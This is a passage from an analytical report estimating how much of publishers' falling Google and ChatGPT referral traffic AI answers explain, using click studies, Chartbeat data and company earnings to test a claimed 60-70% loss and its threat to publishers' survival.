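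Counts of zero-click searches cover more years but are weaker evidence of cause. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) put the American zero-click share at 68% for January to April 2026, up from 60% in 2024, so the share of searches that led to any click fell by about a fifth. But SparkToro, which sells audience research, used one company's panel of users for 2024 and another's for 2026, and acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The clicks it counted also include those on advertisements and Google's own services, so not all of them were visits to publishers.

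The zero-click share depends heavily on whose searches are measured. Dombrowski found a share of 47% in a worldwide panel of almost entirely desktop users, but 66% on American phones. In the worldwide panel, the share rose by fewer than three percentage points between October 2024 and December 2025. Almost all of the rise came from a drop in clicks on ordinary results, while clicks on advertisements held steady. That matches the pattern in the experiment, although Dombrowski couldn't tell which feature of the page was responsible.

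### Where ChatGPT's clicks go

ChatGPT often answers without giving the reader a link to click. A study by the marketing-software company Semrush, described in Search Engine Land's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*, found that ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024. *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), by the web-traffic firm Similarweb, found citations in only 6.8% of American ChatGPT exchanges in May 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. The rate was about 23% for travel and under 4% for professional services.

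Most of the remaining answers don't replace a visit, because people also ask ChatGPT to draft letters and fix computer code, and few of those requests would have taken anyone to a magazine. The questions that matter to publishers are the ones people would otherwise have typed into a search engine, and a citation rate doesn't measure how many there are.

People who leave ChatGPT through a link most often go to Google. MediaPost, citing the same Semrush research, reported that Google received 21.6% of ChatGPT's referral traffic in February 2026 and the next nine sites together received 8.6%. Some of the people sent to Google may go on to a publisher's site, but that takes a second click.

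On 7 May 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT's links more prominent by turning brand names in its answers into links. Visits from ChatGPT rose 158% within a week, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight*, but the share landing on a site's homepage rose from around 30% to about 60%. Search Engine Journal reported that 65% of the pages ChatGPT cites are two or three folders deep in a site, as individual articles usually are. So ChatGPT might use the magazine's garlic article to write an answer, then send the gardener to the homepage of a seed merchant it recommends. The growth in ChatGPT's referrals probably does more for companies with something to sell than for the publishers whose articles inform the answers.

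(The subtitle of the Search Engine Journal article says that 95% of ChatGPT's outbound clicks go to a handful of sites. In the article itself, 95% is the share of ChatGPT users who also use Google.)

### How large a fall these effects can produce

A short formula connects the click studies to the traffic losses Lanzone described:

clicks = searches × [(1 − *a*) × *c₀* + *a* × *c₁*]

Here *a* is the share of searches that get an AI answer, *c₀* is the click rate without one and *c₁* is the click rate with one. The bracket is the average click rate over all searches. At Pew's rates, *c₀* is 15% and *c₁* is 8%. If half of all searches get an AI answer, the average is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 8% = 11.5%, which is 23% below 15%.

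The formula uses the same *c₀* for every search, which assumes that searches with an AI answer would have drawn as many clicks as other searches if the answer had not appeared. In the experiment, the two kinds of search drew 0.61 and 0.66 clicks when Overviews were hidden, which suggests that the assumption is nearly right. The table below applies both Pew's rates and the experiment's revised figure to several values of *a*.

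| Share of searches with an AI answer | Basis for the share | Fall in clicks at Pew's rates | Fall if each answer removes 39.8% of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Xu and colleagues, trending searches, spring 2026 | 6% | 5% |
| 18% | Chapekis and colleagues, March 2025 | 8% | 7% |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, early 2026 | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | Illustration | 23% | 20% |
| 100% | Upper limit | 47% | 40% |

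The share of American searches that show an AI Overview in 2026 is probably nearer 42% than 14%, since the lower figure comes from trending searches, which are an unusual sample, and Similarweb also puts the share above 43%. At that rate, Overviews would cut an average website's clicks from Google by roughly a fifth.

These effects can't produce the 60% to 70% falls Lanzone cited, even if every search gets an AI answer. For a loss that large, the click rate would have to drop from Pew's starting rate of 15% to about 5% across all searches. If only half of searches got an AI answer, the fall couldn't exceed 50% even if nobody who saw one clicked.

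Some publishers are more exposed than average. If all of the gardening magazine's readers arrived through "how" questions, about 84% of the searches that lead to it would get an Overview, and its clicks would fall by about a third. If it also always ranked first among the ordinary results, with the Overview always above it, the loss would be about 40%, which is severe but still well short of 60%.

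Fewer searches could account for part of the difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, Padilla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that people who started using chatbots made about 20% fewer searches. If everyone cut back that much, and 43% of the remaining searches had an Overview, clicks would fall by about 34%. For clicks to fall by 65%, people would have to make 58% fewer searches, and these studies give no evidence of a drop that large.

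A publisher that has lost 60% to 70% of its search visits has therefore probably been hit by something else as well, such as a lower ranking or falling interest in its subject. AI Mode probably didn't cause losses before the spring of 2026, because only 0.34% of the searches SparkToro studied went there. It could have a much larger effect from now on. The marketing agency TechWyse's article *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026* cites Semrush research in which 92% to 94% of AI Mode sessions ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 70% in the experiment. If Semrush is closer to the truth and most searches move to AI Mode, that alone would be enough to explain a fall of 60% to 70%.

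## How far publishers' traffic has fallen and how much AI explains

Experiments on single searches suggest that AI Overviews reduce an average website's clicks from Google by about a fifth, or by about a third if people who use chatbots also search less. Lanzone's figure of 60% to 70% is well above both estimates. Publishers' traffic records can show whether any publisher has lost that much, and comparing those records with the experiments gives a rough idea of how much of the loss AI explains.

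### Visits from Google Search

Most industry figures come from Chartbeat, whose software counts pageviews on its clients' websites and records where each reader came from. Its network covers thousands of sites but leans towards news and media, according to Search Engine Journal's *Search Referral Traffic Down 60% For Small Publishers, Data Shows*. Chartbeat also sells tools for keeping readers on a site, so it benefits when publishers decide to depend less on search.

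Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* that, according to Chartbeat, Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, a decline twice as steep as the year before. That implies a fall of about 20% from July 2024 to July 2025.

Two yearly falls of 40% would leave 36% of the original visits (0.6 × 0.6), a loss of 64%, which is in the middle of Lanzone's range. Chartbeat reported falls of 20% and 40%, which leave 48% (0.8 × 0.6), a loss of 52%. As a group, these publishers' losses were therefore still below the range in the summer of 2026, but a further 20% fall would bring the total loss to about 62%.

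The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting month. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) gives Chartbeat figures for more than 2,500 sites, whose visits from Google Search fell by 33% in the year to November 2025 but by only 21% since May 2023. If both figures are right, visits in November 2024 were about 18% higher than in May 2023 (0.79 ÷ 0.67 = 1.18). The US presidential election was that November, and election months bring news sites far more readers than usual, so some of the 33% fall was probably a return from a peak.

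But the election can't explain most of it. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) shows an almost identical 34% fall from December 2024 to December 2025. The later 40% fall is also hard to blame on a lack of news, since July 2026 had the closing rounds of the football World Cup, which Chartbeat had expected to bring publishers more readers.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cited Similarweb's finding that worldwide search traffic fell by 15% in the year to mid-2025, less than the 20% fall that Chartbeat's figures imply for publishers.

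The decline has since been faster than the industry expected. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a survey of 280 media leaders from 51 countries, who expected to lose 43% of their search referrals over three years. Chartbeat recorded a drop nearly that large in one year. The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026) reports that by August 2026, many American newspaper executives thought the worst of the fall was behind them.

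### Search's share of pageviews

By another Chartbeat measure, search engines supplied 12% of North American publishers' pageviews in the third quarter of 2026, Southern (2026) reported in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* the day before Lanzone spoke. The share was 21% a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*.

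Southern cautioned that a lower share doesn't by itself show that search sent fewer pageviews. Suppose a publisher had 100 pageviews, 21 of them from search. If the total stayed at 100 and search fell to 12, the publisher lost 43% of its search pageviews. But search's share would also fall to 12% if it still sent 21 pageviews while other sources grew 95%, from 79 to 154.

Nobody has reported other traffic nearly doubling. Chartbeat describes total traffic across its network as steady, so the true loss in North America was probably about 43%, close to the 40% fall in visits from Google Search. If total traffic fell by 15% in North America but did not fall in other regions, the loss would be 51%.

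Rijo lists quarterly North American shares of 21%, 20%, 21%, 16%, 13%, 13% and 12%, starting with the first quarter of 2025. Eight points of the nine-point drop came between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, more than a year after Google introduced Overviews in the United States. The share also fell over the year in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks, including Central Asia, where it went from 53% to 33%, so American politics can't be the main reason. In Africa, it rose from 41% to 46%.

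### Small and large publishers

Chartbeat's figure for small publishers is the closest to Lanzone's. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported that over two years, search referrals fell by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day, 47% at sites with 10,000 to 100,000, and 22% at larger ones. If the gardening magazine gets 5,000 pageviews a day, it is in the group that fell by 60%.

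The period these figures cover isn't entirely clear. Chartbeat labels the same three numbers as year-on-year changes, while Axios, which received the data first, says they cover two years. 9to5Google then described them as a one-year fall in visits from Google alone. Two years is the more cautious reading, and it fits the network's other results better, since a loss of 60% in one year would probably mean an even larger loss over two.

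The 22% loss for large publishers over two years looks too low beside the whole network's 34% loss in one year, because large sites presumably supply most of the pageviews. One reason may be that Chartbeat's "search" category includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles in Google's phone apps, where visits fell by only 16% that year. Search visits also seem to have risen before late 2024, which would make the loss over two years smaller than the loss over one.

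*A 2026 study of search behavior* (Kalau, 2026) suggests that small sites suffer more because they publish more short, factual explanations, which an AI Overview can easily replace. That fits the finding that Google writes an Overview for 84% of searches beginning with "how". But small sites may also be more vulnerable to a change in Google's ranking, and Chartbeat's data can't separate the two effects.

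Chatbots have replaced very little of the loss. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots still supplied under 1% of pageviews in Chartbeat's network. Even if all of those pageviews came from ChatGPT, its growth would have added only about two-thirds of a percentage point, while search lost nine points in North America.

A gardening magazine might get slightly more traffic from chatbots than a newspaper. Home and garden sites average 10.6 pageviews per article from AI services, compared with 4.8 for news and media sites. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* concludes that news readers get their answer and leave, but the numbers don't show that, because chatbots may be spreading their links across more news articles.

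### All visits to American news sites

Lanzone's figure might also refer to all visits, not just those from search. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) includes a chart of Similarweb data on visits from every source to top American news sites. Visits fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, a drop of 30%. A drop of 60% to 70% would have left between 20 and 27 million.

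Even 30% probably exaggerates the lasting decline, because the chart starts at its peak, in the month of the election. Whole-year averages avoid that problem. Weekly pageviews across Chartbeat's network averaged 7.64 billion in 2024 and 7.19 billion in 2025, a 6% fall that Chartbeat considers normal after a year with so many elections. But these figures exclude the steep search losses of 2026, and a network total can hide heavy losses at small sites.

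Combining the Similarweb chart with Chartbeat's shares gives the best case for Lanzone's figure among large publishers. If search supplied 21% of the 68 million visits at the start and 12% of the 47.6 million at the end, visits from search fell 60%, from 14.3 million to 5.7 million. The calculation mixes two groups of publishers, treats pageviews as visits and starts from the election peak, so the true fall is probably smaller. It also implies that visits from all other sources fell 22%, and AI answers are a less obvious explanation for that.

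### DMG Media's 89%

Some of the most alarming figures are for click-through rates, not visits. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail and Metro, told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2025 that its click-through rate had fallen by as much as 89%. The Verge was still citing the figure in October 2026, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

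The 89% compares desktop searches with and without an AI Overview. Of the searches without one, 25.2% led to a visit to the Mail's website, compared with 2.8% of those with one. The fall on phones was 87%. The drop in the Mail's total visits from Google would be smaller, because many searches have no Overview. If Overviews appeared on a quarter of the searches that showed the Mail, it would lose about 22% of those visits, and if they appeared on 42%, it would lose about 37%. To lose 60%, it would need Overviews on two-thirds of those searches.

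The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of an Overview. Someone who types "Daily Mail" wants that website and will nearly always click, and Google has little reason to write an Overview for such a search. Many such searches would raise the click-through rate for results without an Overview. DMG Media also had an interest in the outcome. In its *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*, it supported bringing Overviews and AI Mode within the CMA's scope and asked the regulator to add Google's Gemini assistant.

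According to the CMA's *Publishers roundtable summary 7 July 2025* (2025), another publisher told the regulator that its click-through rate had fallen 70% on desktop and 52% on phones since the start of April 2025, and blamed a large increase in searches with an Overview. The desktop figure matches the top of Lanzone's range, but again it isn't a count of visits.

A site's clicks can fall by less than its click-through rate if Google shows the site more often. The PPA, which represents British magazine publishers, says its members report lower click-through rates but more impressions (appearances of a link in the results). If a magazine's click-through rate fell by 70% while its impressions rose by 50%, it would keep 0.3 × 1.5 = 45% of its clicks, a 55% drop.

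### Which publishers match Lanzone's figure

Two trade association surveys found much smaller losses, though both date from spring 2025, before the steepest part of the decline. Digital Content Next collected figures from 19 American companies, including major newsrooms and global entertainment brands, according to *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* (Tobitt, 2025).

The British Association of Online Publishers studied eight large publishing groups with a combined 10.8 billion pageviews. In *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, Reeves (2026) projected from the groups' fall over a single quarter that visits from Google would halve by the third quarter of 2027. The arithmetic is right if visits fall by the same percentage every quarter, but one quarter is too short to establish that trend. The fall could also be partly seasonal, and there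 are no figures from a year earlier to check this.

| Publishers | Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sites in Chartbeat's network | Visits from search engines | Two years, reported March 2026 | −60% |
| Medium-sized sites | Visits from search engines | Same two years | −47% |
| Large sites | Visits from search engines | Same two years | −22% |
| Hundreds of publishers in Chartbeat's network | Visits from Google Search | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
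| 19 American companies | Visits from Google Search, median | May and June 2025, compared with a year earlier | −10% |
| Eight British publishing groups | Visits from Google Search | First to second quarter of 2025 | −7.1% |
| Top American news sites | All visits | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% |

Small publishers are the only group whose losses reach Lanzone's range, and their 60% fall is at its lower end. Because that figure is for the whole group, some of them must have lost more, as have a few better-known sites. AllMind AI's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, a machine-written summary of a news report, reports a 97% fall for the technology site Digital Trends.

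Google Search supplied 35.5% of The New York Times's traffic, down from 44% three years earlier, according to Similarweb figures that Abu-Fadel cites. If the newspaper's total traffic stayed the same, its visits from Google fell by about a fifth.

Lanzone's figure is therefore plausible for a small publisher's search visits over two years. It's too high for most large publishers, and nothing here supports it as a typical fall in all visits. VandeHei (2026) also exaggerated when he wrote, in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, that Google had "basically stopped" sending people to websites, including that of Axios, which he runs. But the same article cites Chartbeat's 34% fall, which means Google was still sending publishers about two-thirds as many visits as a year earlier.

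### How much of the fall AI explains

Nobody has directly measured how much of publishers' loss comes from AI, but the click experiments allow a rough estimate. Publishers in Chartbeat's network lost about 52% of their visits from Google Search between July 2024 and July 2026, nearly the whole time AI Overviews have existed. The experiment that hid Overviews implies a loss from AI of about 17%, a third of the total. If everyone also searched less, as chatbot users do, the loss from AI would be 34%, or about two-thirds of the total.

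AI therefore probably explains between a third and two-thirds of the average publisher's loss. The upper figure is on the high side because not everyone uses a chatbot. But neither figure includes AI Mode, which may have taken many more visits since Google began steering people towards it in May 2026. Sites that mostly answer "how" questions will also have lost more than the average to Overviews.

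Google Discover provides a second rough check. Readers don't type a question into Discover, so an AI answer to a search can't directly replace a visit from it. But visits from both Discover and Google Search should fall when people lose interest in the news. From December 2024 to December 2025, Discover visits fell by 16% and Search visits by 34%. If both would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion, something specific to search removed 21% of the remaining Search visits (0.66 ÷ 0.84 = 0.79). The same calculation gives 15% with the November figures Tobitt reported, which were 21% for Discover and 33% for Search.

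Those results are close to the one-fifth drop that the experiments predict for Overviews. Discover is an imperfect comparison, though, because Google can change what it shows there at any time. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that traffic from both Discover and Google Search has since fallen more steeply, which suggests that AI answers explain only part of the past year's decline.

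Some publishers see a direct link to AI in their own traffic figures. In an NPR report that Michigan Public republished, Helen Havlak, publisher of The Verge, said that much of the site's decline in Google traffic lined up "pretty clearly" with the rise of Overviews. But as Kalau points out, two things happening at the same time doesn't prove that one caused the other.

AI also sped up an older trend toward searches that end without a click. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) puts the zero-click share at 49% in 2019, well below SparkToro's figures for 2024 and 2026. The share of searches that led to a click fell by about 5% a year up to 2024 and by about 10% a year afterwards. The faster decline fits the arrival of AI Overviews, but the figures come from different panels, so the pace is uncertain.

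### Other causes of the decline

Google regularly changes how it ranks pages, and a site that drops in the results loses clicks even if no AI answer appears. The British magazines' rising impressions are evidence against ranking changes as the main cause, because a site that Google had demoted would usually appear less often. Ranking changes could still be the main cause if Google is showing the magazines for more searches but lower on the page, which would also reduce their click-through rates.

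Publishers have also become more exposed to changes in Discover. Between 2023 and 2025, ordinary web search fell from 51% to 27% of the visits Google sent news publishers, while Discover rose from 37% to 67.5%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* (2025) reported these figures from the search-analytics firm NewzDash.

This shift helps explain why some early data showed no decline. An earlier Chartbeat study of 565 American and British news sites, covered in Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*, found that search supplied a stable share of traffic. The study counted Discover as search, so growth in Discover visits could hide losses from the rest of search. When Discover visits began to fall too, they no longer made up for those losses.

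**Social networks.** A fall in visits from Facebook or X can't explain a fall in visits from Google, since Chartbeat counts the two separately. It could reduce total traffic, but Chartbeat found that visits from social networks were broadly stable over the two years when search traffic fell sharply. PPC Land reported that social networks' share grew in several regions in the second quarter of 2026. Facebook made its big cuts to news traffic earlier, which may have left some publishers more dependent on Google when AI Overviews arrived.

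**Video, creators and news fatigue.** People who get their news from YouTube or TikTok, or who are tired of the news, may search for fewer articles. Google would then show publishers' links less often, but the British magazines report that it shows theirs more often. News fatigue should also hurt news sites most, but Digiday reported that the median fall in the Digital Content Next survey was 7% for news brands and 14% for others.

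Health charities have lost visits too, and McPhee (2026), in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*, links their losses to Google's long AI summaries for health searches. Boredom with politics is unlikely to stop people from looking up their symptoms. Video and news fatigue may reduce how often people visit news sites out of habit, but they don't explain the pattern of lost search traffic well.

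Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI isn't the root cause of publishers' problems. He points instead to a long decline in direct traffic, from people who go straight to a publisher's site, and in branded traffic, from people who search for a publisher by name. He attributes these problems partly to changes in what audiences want.

This could also explain some of the fall in search visits. When a loyal reader types "Daily Mail" into Google and clicks the first result, the visit counts as search traffic. If that reader loses the habit, the Mail's search traffic falls for a reason unrelated to AI answers. The 22% fall in non-search visits to top American news sites in the combined calculation also fits his argument, though the election peak probably accounts for part of it.

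Chartbeat's data suggests the opposite. Direct traffic was stable in its network up to early 2026, and Southern reported in September that it had grown. Clicks from one page of a site to another rose from about 38% of pageviews in 2024 to 41% in late 2025. Visits without referrer data, which often come from emails and messaging apps, rose from 7% in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. Some of those could be search visits whose referrer data was lost, but even if the whole three-point increase came from search, it would be too small to account for the nine points that search lost in North America.

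Clarkson-Bennett may be right about well-known newspapers with many loyal readers, but his explanation fits small publishers less well, and they have lost the largest share of their search visits. Few people search for a small gardening magazine by name. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because some regular readers first find a site through search. A publisher that loses new readers to AI answers this year may have fewer regular readers in a few years.

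Publishers could test part of his claim by comparing visits from Google searches that include their name with visits from searches that don't. If AI answers are the main cause of the decline, visits from searches without the name should fall much faster. If readers are losing the habit of visiting the publisher, visits from searches with the name should fall too. None of the industry figures here are broken down this way.

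### Google's reply

Google disputes that it is sending much less traffic to the web. Elizabeth Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that the total number of unpaid clicks from Google Search to websites was "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier.

She also said that the average click had become more valuable, because people were less likely to return quickly to the results page. In late October 2026, Abu-Fadel was still citing her claim about click volume as Google's position. According to Digital Content Next, Google also says that AI makes people search more.

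Reid published no click counts to support any of this, so outsiders can't check it. The experiment with hidden Overviews found neither extra searches nor longer visits, which counts against the claims about more searches and better clicks.

Reid's claim about total clicks could still be true even though publishers have lost visits. At the experiment's rates, Overviews reduce clicks per search by about 17%, so the total would stay the same if searches grew by about 20% for any reason. The total also covers all websites, including shops and forums. Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others gained, and if Reddit gains the clicks that the gardening magazine loses, Google's total doesn't change.

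Google has given conflicting descriptions of the state of the web, neither of which is a measurement of search traffic. Nick Fox, a senior vice president, has said that "the web is thriving". But Fortune (2025) reported that Google wrote in the court case over its advertising business that "the open web is already in rapid decline". Google was arguing that a forced break-up would speed up the decline and hurt publishers that rely on display advertising.

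Better data may come from Britain, where the competition regulator ordered Google on 3 June 2026 to give publishers engagement data for material that appears in its AI features, according to the British Copyright Council. Publishers could use this data to compare clicks from AI answers with clicks from ordinary results, but they would still have to estimate how many readers would have visited if Google had shown no AI answer.

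## When a loss of traffic threatens a publisher's survival

Many publishers have lost a large share of their search visits and are still in business. Whether such a loss puts a publisher out of business depends mostly on how much of its income came from those visits and how much monthly profit it made before losing them.

### What "existential" means here

A threat to a publisher is existential if it could put the publisher out of business. A publisher closes when it can no longer pay its staff and suppliers, and nobody will lend it money or buy it. Katz took Lanzone's remark in this sense, as a warning about the survival of digital publishers.

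A publisher can survive for decades on lower profits, and it can also survive the end of one way of making money. Mike Reed, who runs the American newspaper group USA TODAY Co. (formerly Gannett), told the media newsletter The Rebooting that the traditional Google search business model is "dead". He expects his company to outlive it by getting readers to register, subscribe and return through newsletters.

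The survival of a publisher is also different from the survival of its journalism. A local newspaper can stay solvent by dismissing most of its reporters, but its town then loses coverage of the council and the courts. Glaser (2026), in *Google search continues its march into oblivion*, points readers to a collection of studies on how the decline of local news affects communities. That harm does not appear in a publisher's accounts. Journalism can also outlast its publisher, if the company fails and its reporters start their own newsletters.

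In debates about AI, "existential risk" usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, but Lanzone was talking only about publishers. The Information joked about the two meanings in September, writing that AI people worry about wiping out publishers as well as humanity.

### How visits become money

Advertisers usually pay per thousand views of an advertisement, a price known as CPM. If each page carries five advertisements at an average CPM of $3, a thousand page views earn the publisher $15.

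Affiliate income depends on the shop's terms as well as on visits. Suppose 1,000 people read a magazine's review of garlic presses, 50 click through to a shop, and five buy a $20 press. At a 4% commission, the magazine earns $4. In May 2026, Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google’s AI search overhaul* reported that Amazon had halved its commission rates for some publishers. At half the rate, the magazine would earn $2, even if it lost no readers to AI search.

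Search also helps publishers find subscribers. A reader might arrive from Google for one article, come back a few times, sign up for a newsletter and eventually pay. The Lenfest Institute cites 2022 research by INMA, an association of news publishers, which found that a median of 0.6% of visitors became subscribers across 166 publishers. At that rate, a publisher that loses 300 subscribers a month needs 50,000 monthly visitors to replace them. If 20,000 of those visitors came from search and 65% of them stopped coming, the publisher would gain 78 fewer subscribers each month. Its existing subscribers would keep paying, so the damage would take a year or more to become obvious.

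### A worked example

A website with 10 million visits a month and two pages per visit serves 20 million pages. At $15 in advertising revenue per thousand pages, it earns $300,000 a month. If its monthly costs are $270,000, it has a surplus of $30,000.

If 40% of visits come from search and search visits fall by 65%, the site loses 2.6 million visits, or 26% of the total. Revenue drops by the same percentage, to $222,000, and the surplus becomes a loss of $48,000. The table shows this case alongside smaller falls in search visits and a site that depends more on search.

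| Share of visits from search | Fall in search visits | Monthly revenue | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | $300,000 | $30,000 surplus |
| 40% | 17%, the estimated effect of AI Overviews alone | $279,600 | $9,600 surplus |
| 40% | 22%, Chartbeat's two-year figure for large sites | $273,600 | $3,600 surplus |
| 40% | 65%, the middle of Lanzone's range | $222,000 | $48,000 loss |
| 80% | 17% | $259,200 | $10,800 loss |
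| 80% | 65% | $144,000 | $126,000 loss |

With a surplus of 10% of revenue, the site starts losing money once it loses 10% of its visits. That takes a 25% fall in search visits if search supplies 40% of the total, but only 12.5% if it supplies 80%. Lanzone's figure of 60% to 70% is too high for most large publishers, but his warning still holds for sites with thin margins, because a much smaller fall can push them into loss.

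The example treats all visits as equally valuable, which probably overstates the damage. Rijo (2026) reported in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* that Reed called search visitors his company's lowest-value users by CPM. If pages opened from search earned $10 per thousand instead of $15, and other pages earned enough to keep total revenue at $300,000, the 65% fall would cost the first site $52,000 rather than $78,000, still leaving it with a loss of $22,000 a month.

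Income that doesn't depend on visits helps more. If half of the $300,000 came from subscriptions that held steady, the same fall in search visits would cost $39,000 and leave a loss of only $9,000. The site could close that gap by cutting costs by about 3%.

Without subscriptions, the publisher would have to cut costs by 18%, or by 47% if search had supplied 80% of its visits. An 18% cut is painful but possible, though a site that publishes fewer articles will probably attract fewer readers. Cutting nearly half would leave a very different business. Savings could delay these cuts. $500,000 would cover a monthly loss of $48,000 for about ten months, but a loss of $126,000 for only about four.

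Very small publishers don't fit this example well. At $15 per thousand pageviews, a gardening magazine with 5,000 a day earns about $2,250 a month, hardly enough to employ anyone. If its owner writes it in the evenings, it can survive almost any loss of income as long as the owner still enjoys the work.

### Layoffs that companies blame on search

On 2 December 2026, Business Insider told employees that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chief executive Christian Baesler, in a memo, blamed less reliable traffic from search and social platforms, and AI that answers more questions directly. The company had cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, when Baesler's predecessor, Barbara Peng, said that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic. If it hired nobody in between, the two rounds would remove about 41% of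 the staff (0.79 × 0.75 = 0.59 remaining).

AI is a better explanation for the second round than for the first. Futurism's *End of Org Search As We Know It*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews existed for only the last of those three years, so they can't explain the earlier losses. Business Insider's owner, Axel Springer, is privately held, so outsiders can't check either explanation against quarterly accounts. Business Insider plans to launch a premium subscription early in 2027, so its owner evidently expects it to survive.

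The British magazine group Future has cut jobs twice in 2026. *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the group planned 45 editorial redundancies at its technology titles in January, and that chief executive Kevin Li Ying told staff in the autumn that the latest cuts were "primarily driven by the decline in search". The British audience of one of the technology titles, Tom's Guide, is 55% smaller than before AI Overviews launched. This is an unusually severe loss because the figure covers readers from every source, though it doesn't include the site's readers in other countries.

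The Verge reported that Future also laid off all six dedicated staff at Android Central, a site about phones. Future says it will keep publishing the site. If it does so without a dedicated newsroom, the title will survive without most of what made it a publication.

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, is a listed company, so its complaint is easier to check. Chief executive Vivek Shah said in November that visits from unpaid Google results had fallen about 37% in the third quarter of 2026, after a 23% fall a year earlier, which makes a combined fall of 51%. Yet Rijo reported that revenue from advertising and performance marketing fell only 7.7% over the past year, and total revenue 5.6%. If nothing else had changed, Google visits would have supplied only about a fifth of that advertising and marketing revenue (7.7 ÷ 37 = 0.21).

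Ziff Davis is also cutting its staff by 10% this year. Lost traffic may be part of the reason, but AI now writes more than 90% of its code changes, so the company may simply need fewer programmers. Ziff Davis also wrote down the value of its technology and shopping business by $29.6 million, which means it expects less from those sites than it once did. Shah said the company was "not planning on a search recovery".

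All of these companies are still operating, but they are large or have large owners. Small sites have lost the greatest share of their search visits. They usually don't hold earnings calls where they would explain a failure, so closures caused by AI search would be easy to miss.

### What USA TODAY Co. blames and what its accounts show

USA TODAY Co.'s revenue fell by 7.4% to $519.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, about $41 million less than a year earlier. Rijo reported that indirect digital advertising, which relies on visitors arriving from search, fell by 32% to an annual rate of roughly $100 million. That is a loss of about $12 million a quarter, or a little over 25% of the total drop. Print and commercial business accounted for most of the decline, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026), while revenue from digital-only subscriptions grew.

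Search explains only part of the advertising loss as well. The company also blamed the departure of an advertising partner and a Google rule against "back button hijacking", a trick that shows readers an extra page of advertisements or recommendations when they try to leave a site. PPC Land reported that the finance chief described the three causes of the previous quarter's loss as "fairly equal in size". If the same split held in the third quarter, search cost the company about $4 million, a tenth of its lost revenue.

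That $4 million matters more to profit than to revenue, because a publisher saves very little when fewer people read an article it has already paid for. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some one-off items, fell by $21 million, or 36%, to $36.6 million. Lost search traffic could account for about a fifth of that fall.

After interest on its debt, the company's remaining profit is much smaller. In mid-2025 it owed nearly $1.02 billion at an average interest rate of 9.31%, New Jersey Globe reported, which comes to about $24 million in interest per quarter. It planned to repay more that year, so the interest is probably lower now, but $24 million would be about two-thirds of the latest quarter's adjusted EBITDA. A company without that debt could absorb the same loss of search visits far more easily.

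The cost-cutting also began before the company put so much emphasis on search. In November 2026 it announced a programme to save $100 million a year, but it had already announced one of the same size in July 2025. Reed told staff then that the company needed to cut costs because of "static revenue trends", according to Poynter. Digital advertising was still growing by 4% a year.

The company's net profit or loss is a poor guide to its health. Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* reported that its net loss narrowed from $39.2 million to $4.6 million. Asset sales and a tax benefit helped reduce the loss, even as operating profit was falling. Earlier in the year, when the company was also earning money from AI licensing, it made a net profit of $19.9 million in one quarter, according to PPC Land.

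### Publishers that grew with fewer search visits

People Inc., which publishes People and Travel + Leisure, lost half of its Google search traffic in two years, but its digital revenue grew by 14% to $355 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to AdExchanger's *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?* Google search's share of its traffic had fallen from about 70% to about 30% in five years.

In the third quarter, the loss of search visits reduced People Inc.'s automated advertising sales, and its total digital advertising revenue fell by 3%. Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* reported that digital advertising grew at most listed media companies that quarter, with People Inc. and BuzzFeed the notable exceptions.

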